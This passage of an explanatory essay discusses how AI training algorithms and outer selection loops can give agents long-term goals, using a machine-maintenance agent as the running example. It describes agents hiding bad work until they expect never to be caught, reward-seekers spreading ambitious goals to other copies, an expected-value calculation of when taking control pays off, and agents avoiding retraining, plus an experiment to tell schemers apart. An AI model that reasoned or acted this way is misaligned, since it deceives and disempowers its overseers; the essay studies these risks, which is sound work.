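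Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost always defected. REINFORCE makes an action more likely according to the reward credited to it, and with a discount factor of 0, each action was credited only with its immediate reward. The proposal to start each visit with the machine as the last visit left it could fail for the same reason. If the algorithm credits an action only with reward from the same visit, an agent can repeatedly inherit machines it ruined without learning to avoid the shortcut.

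The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several agents side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of agents from the best 20 per cent. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own learning algorithm still ignored the next step.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that selection among agents works over a longer period than each agent's own learning. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over several steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but they did not when the outer loop counted only one step of reward. The second explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward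 when the algorithm compares agents.

This correlation can skew an algorithm's estimates even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning's estimate for each action is its average immediate reward. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly gets −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. In three of five runs, the two estimates stayed close and the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The same happened in two of another five runs, which Carlsmith reprints.

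Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that a different agent benefits from each act of cooperation. It reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten agents and the shortest interval, the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made a recommender change its users' interests faster.

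Context swapping would send each maintenance agent to a different machine every time. This removes a reason to invest in later visits, and so a reason to leave the machine in good condition. By contrast, a company that trains several agents and keeps the one whose machines run best over the next quarter adds an outer loop, which lengthens the incentivized episode without changing any agent's reward function. Carlsmith thinks such selection may exert much weaker pressure than ordinary training updates.

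### An agent rewarded for predictions

Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks gives no general reason to expect long-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. After training, it also writes the tests for its later work, so it could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then collect high rewards on later tasks. They think this worry is unfounded because training maximised the reward for each task separately. The REINFORCE result supports them, but the other results show that whether such goals arise also depends on the algorithm and on any selection outside it.

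They claim more broadly that a long-term goal will emerge consistently only if it is correlated with the short-term objective or causally related to it. A forecast creates such a correlation by design. In a footnote, they accept that short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI meant to have such goals.

A commenter on the essay described a system that learns to write plans for long-term profit by imitating human-written plans. Its goal is short-term, because it only has to produce a good plan now. The commenter thought such a system might not prepare in advance to disempower people, but might disempower them if it found it already had the means. Someone replied that this seemed closer to a long-term agent, because if the system could predict that disempowering people would be useful, its earlier plans would presumably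 include steps towards it.

The commenter gave the example of a system that wants a low number in the memory cell that records its error during the current episode. It would overwrite the number if it could before the episode ended, but it would not write plans to manipulate people into changing it later. This example addresses the system's own goal, but its plans could still be dangerous. A plan that gains power for the company may score well because power is profitable, and people could carry it out even if the system has no interest in the result.

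Another commenter described how people could accidentally lengthen agents' horizons. Suppose 95 per cent of agents have short-term goals and hide bad work whenever they can, while 5 per cent have long-term goals and behave well for now. Months later, people discover some of the hidden work and train agents against hiding it. This might produce honest agents, but it might also favour the 5 per cent, which hide nothing until they expect never to be caught. An operator who finds worn bearings long after a visit and adds those cases to the training data faces the same uncertainty.

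### How a reward-seeker might become ambitious

An agent might also acquire long-term goals after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay that calls its analysis speculative, considers AIs whose main aim is to do well in training and evaluations. It treats them as safer in several ways than schemers with a single goal for the whole world. Many would need few resources to be satisfied. Each running copy might care only about its own reward, so it would report another copy's misconduct if doing so earned it reward. Many would misbehave visibly because they have no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

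The essay argues that these aims may be unstable. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone assigns it a very ambitious task. It might hide a mistake and then need to keep it hidden. A copy that has always sought reward might find strong evidence that nobody is giving rewards any more, and begin to reconsider its aims. An ambitious copy would have a reason to spread its goal to others through shared memory, messages or code. Copies that care only about present reward have less reason to protect their aims, so the ambitious goal could gradually replace theirs.

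When training continues while the AI is in use, each action still has to earn reward, which leaves less room for the AI's aims to drift. But designers may use a learned value to estimate how much each action contributes to the success of the whole deployment. The AI might then treat the deployment as one episode and coordinate its actions across it, though the essay leaves the details uncertain. If a maintenance agent's training carried value from each visit into the next, years of separate visits could become a single long task.

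### A limited dislike of damage

An agent can care about the future and still have too little to gain from taking control to make an attempt worthwhile. Suppose it values an intact machine at 10 units and extra output at nothing. It expects a 20 per cent chance that someone will ruin the machine if the operators keep control, and a 5 per cent chance if it takes control itself, so control is worth 1.5 units to it. If an attempt succeeds four times in five and the agent loses 10 units when it fails, trying loses it 0.8 units on average. An agent that values all output would gain 5 units from controlling the machine, as in the earlier examples, so it would gain 2 units on average from the same attempt.

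The limited agent holds back only if an attempt to take control is likely enough to fail. If it is so capable that only one attempt in a hundred fails, it gains by trying. Redwood Research similarly concludes that AIs whose wishes are easy to satisfy may eventually find that taking control is the most reliable way to secure them. The limit also has to apply to the total value the agent places on everything it cares about. If the agent values each of a thousand machines at 10 units and one attempt would give it control of all of them, control is worth 1,500 units.

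An agent that only dislikes causing damage itself has less reason to scheme than one that wants no damage to occur. The first agent has no reason to stop operators from wearing out their own machine. It might want continued access to repair or hide damage it had already caused, but if it left no damage behind, later power would not serve its aim.

An experiment could show which kind of goal each form of training produces. Researchers would train copies of the same model on the same maintenance tasks, with end-state checks, learned values, forecasts of total output, or forecasts of damage alone. They would then offer each copy new choices that cost a little reward during the visit and have effects only after the last moment to which its training feedback could respond. The likely choices are:

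| Goal | Repairs its own hidden damage | Prevents damage by others | Takes control to raise output | Avoids retraining that would change its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is intact when I stop | No | No | No | No |
| I cause no lasting damage | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| The machine stays intact | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The machine produces as much as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

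The second and third goals might lead an agent to avoid retraining if it expected its retrained self to be careless. The researchers could make each choice require a larger sacrifice to measure how much the agent would give up. They could also increase the number of machines at stake to see whether its concern has a limit.

A scheming agent might recognise the test and choose whatever looked safe. Researchers could therefore run each test twice, giving the agent convincing evidence that training is continuing in one run and that it has ended in the other. An agent that repairs hidden damage in both runs probably cares about the machine. An agent that makes repairs only while it expects feedback is more likely to be seeking reward. If an agent works carefully while it expects feedback and takes control when it believes training is over, it is behaving as a schemer would, but a reward-seeker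 that has started to reconsider its aims might do the same. To tell these two apart, researchers would also need evidence of why the agent behaved well during training.
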